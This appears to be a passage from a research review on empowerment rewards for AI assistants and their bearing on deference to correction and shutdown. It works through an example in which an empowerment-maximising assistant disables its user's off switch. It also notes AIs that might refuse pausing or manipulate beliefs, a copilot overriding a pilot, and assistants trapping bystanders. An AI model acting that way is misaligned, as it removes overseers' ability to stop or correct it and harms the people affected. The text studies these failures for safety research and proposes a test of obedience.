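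### Rewarding people's ability to affect outcomes

Some researchers avoid the question of what people want by rewarding an assistant for increasing what they can do. The measure is called empowerment. For a person's actions A and the later state of the world S, it is

empowerment = max I(A; S)

where I is mutual information and the maximum is over ways of choosing the actions. Someone who can reliably reach any of four rooms has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment. If a crate blocks the way to two of them, she has 1 bit. Opening another door to a room she can already reach adds nothing.

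Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) tested this in *AvE* with a simulated person trapped by heavy blocks that only the assistant could move. When the person started at the centre of the grid, an assistant that tried to infer the goal always succeeded if it had to choose between two candidates and one was right. It succeeded only about half the time if it considered every space a candidate or if its list left out the right goal. When it failed, it had put a block on the goal. The empowerment assistant always succeeded, but the person took nearly twice as many steps as with the best version of goal inference.

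They also had 20 people play Lunar Lander, a difficult video game, with a copilot that could change their inputs. Adding an empowerment bonus to the copilot's ordinary reward for landing raised successful landings from 17% to 33%. The bonus only roughly approximated empowerment, using how widely the lander's final positions varied in ten random simulations. When the researchers gave the bonus too much weight, the copilot tended to hover, overriding the pilot's attempts to land, because a lander in the air has more possible futures than one on the ground.

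In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) replaced the maximum with the information in the actions that the person actually takes. They proved that, over a long enough horizon, raising this quantity raises a lower bound on how well the person does on average, if every state is reachable and the person's possible goals are spread evenly over the states. But people's goals are not spread evenly. For example, a couple who choose to have a child will have fewer options for holidays. An assistant that maximised their empowerment might try to prevent the birth.

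### Stopping where the user should decide

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) describes the version closest to deference, a coding assistant. The method cuts each human-written program at a random point and uses a language model to calculate how probable the next stretch of code was. It then trains the assistant to write the longest stretch whose joint probability stays above a threshold.

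Suppose the threshold is 50% and the next five tokens have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.85, 0.8 and 0.3. The joint probability is 58% after four tokens and 17% after five, so the assistant learns to stop after four. The fifth token is probably where the programmer made a choice.

In a study with 18 programmers, 78% preferred this assistant to a strong alternative. They accepted its suggestions 31% more often and later deleted 26% fewer of the characters they had accepted. This method hands control back to the user when the model is uncertain about the fifth token, whereas sharpening would make the model more certain about it.

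But predictable steps can be important too. A command that deletes old files may be the most predictable next line in a script and also the one the user would most want to decide on. The study also didn't test the kind of correction that matters for safety. Users could reject a suggestion, but nobody told the assistant to abandon a task it was carrying out.

### Empowerment and the off switch

An assistant that maximised its user's empowerment might not protect its own off switch. Being able to use the switch is part of what the user can do, but so is getting the assistant's help, which she loses when she switches it off.

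Suppose the assistant will run for ten steps, and she has 3 bits of empowerment per step while it is on and 1 bit per step if it is off. At the start she has one chance to switch it off, which adds at most 1 bit. If there is a 30% chance that she will do so, leaving the switch alone gives her at most 1 + 0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 10 = 25 bits, while disabling it gives her 30. An assistant that maximised her empowerment would therefore disable the switch.

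Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a more careful measure, in which a person's power depends on how reliably they could achieve each of many possible goals. If C(g) is the probability of achieving goal g, with a discount for delay, a person's power is

I = log₂ Σ C(g)²

Being certain of achieving any one of four goals gives 2 bits, while a 50% chance at each gives 0 bits, because squaring the probabilities penalises unreliable options. The researchers expect this objective to encourage an AI to follow orders and accept correction without any special rule, but they acknowledge that their AI might sometimes refuse to be paused, or might manipulate people's beliefs.

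### Whose power counts

Deference is owed to particular people, and an empowerment reward has to specify whose power it measures. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) put a user, a bystander and an assistant in small grid worlds and trained the assistant to help only the user. They then compared the bystander's empowerment with what it would have been if the assistant had moved at random.

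Assistants that maximised the user's empowerment reduced the bystander's in 27% to 56% of layouts, depending on what the assistant could do. Some stayed on the bystander's goal. Others left the bystander trapped in a corner because freeing them did not help the user. Assistants that inferred the user's goal reduced the bystander's empowerment more often, in 49% to 96% of layouts. The highest figure came from assistants that could freeze the bystander.

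Yang and colleagues also tried rewarding the sum of both people's empowerment. They looked at 106 layouts in which the original assistant had disempowered the bystander. The new reward increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of them and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user achieved less. The researchers chose to weight the two people equally, and they point out that there is no correct answer about whom to prioritise.

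Heitzig and Potham build a preference for equality into their total, which in its simplest form is −log₂ Σ 2^(−I), where I is a person's power in bits and the sum covers everyone affected. Two people with 2 bits each give a total of 1, while one person with 3 bits and another with 1 bit give only 0.68. This total protects bystanders better than a reward for one user's power. It also gives a stranger's power the same weight as an operator's, so it cannot by itself establish who is entitled to give the AI orders.

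None of these rewards needs labels, but they all depend on people outside the model. Myers and colleagues assume that the assistant can see the person's actions, while Ellis and colleagues use code that people wrote. Heitzig and Potham's AI never learns anyone's actual goals, but it needs a model of how people would behave if they had a given goal. Empowerment, the strongest label-free candidate for teaching deference, is therefore not strictly an intrinsic signal.

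### The missing test

Neither the self-training experiments described above, from majority voting to ICM, nor the empowerment studies measured whether an intrinsic reward changes how a model responds to correction or shutdown. The closest evidence is that training on majority votes sometimes made models refuse harmful requests more often and sometimes less often. Refusing a stranger's harmful request is very different from obeying an operator's order to stop, so we can infer little about deference from either result.

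A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could give an agent a long task, have an authorised operator interrupt it partway through, and compare how often it stops before and after training on an intrinsic reward. In some runs, the agent should have good reason to think the operator is mistaken, since obeying an order it agrees with reveals little about deference. In others, the order should come from someone with no authority, to check whether the agent simply obeys everyone.

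The researchers would also need to repeat the training with random rewards and with correct answers to check whether any change came from the intrinsic reward or from training in general. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in obedience as small as 98% to 95%, they would need about 600 interrupted runs before training and another 600 after.
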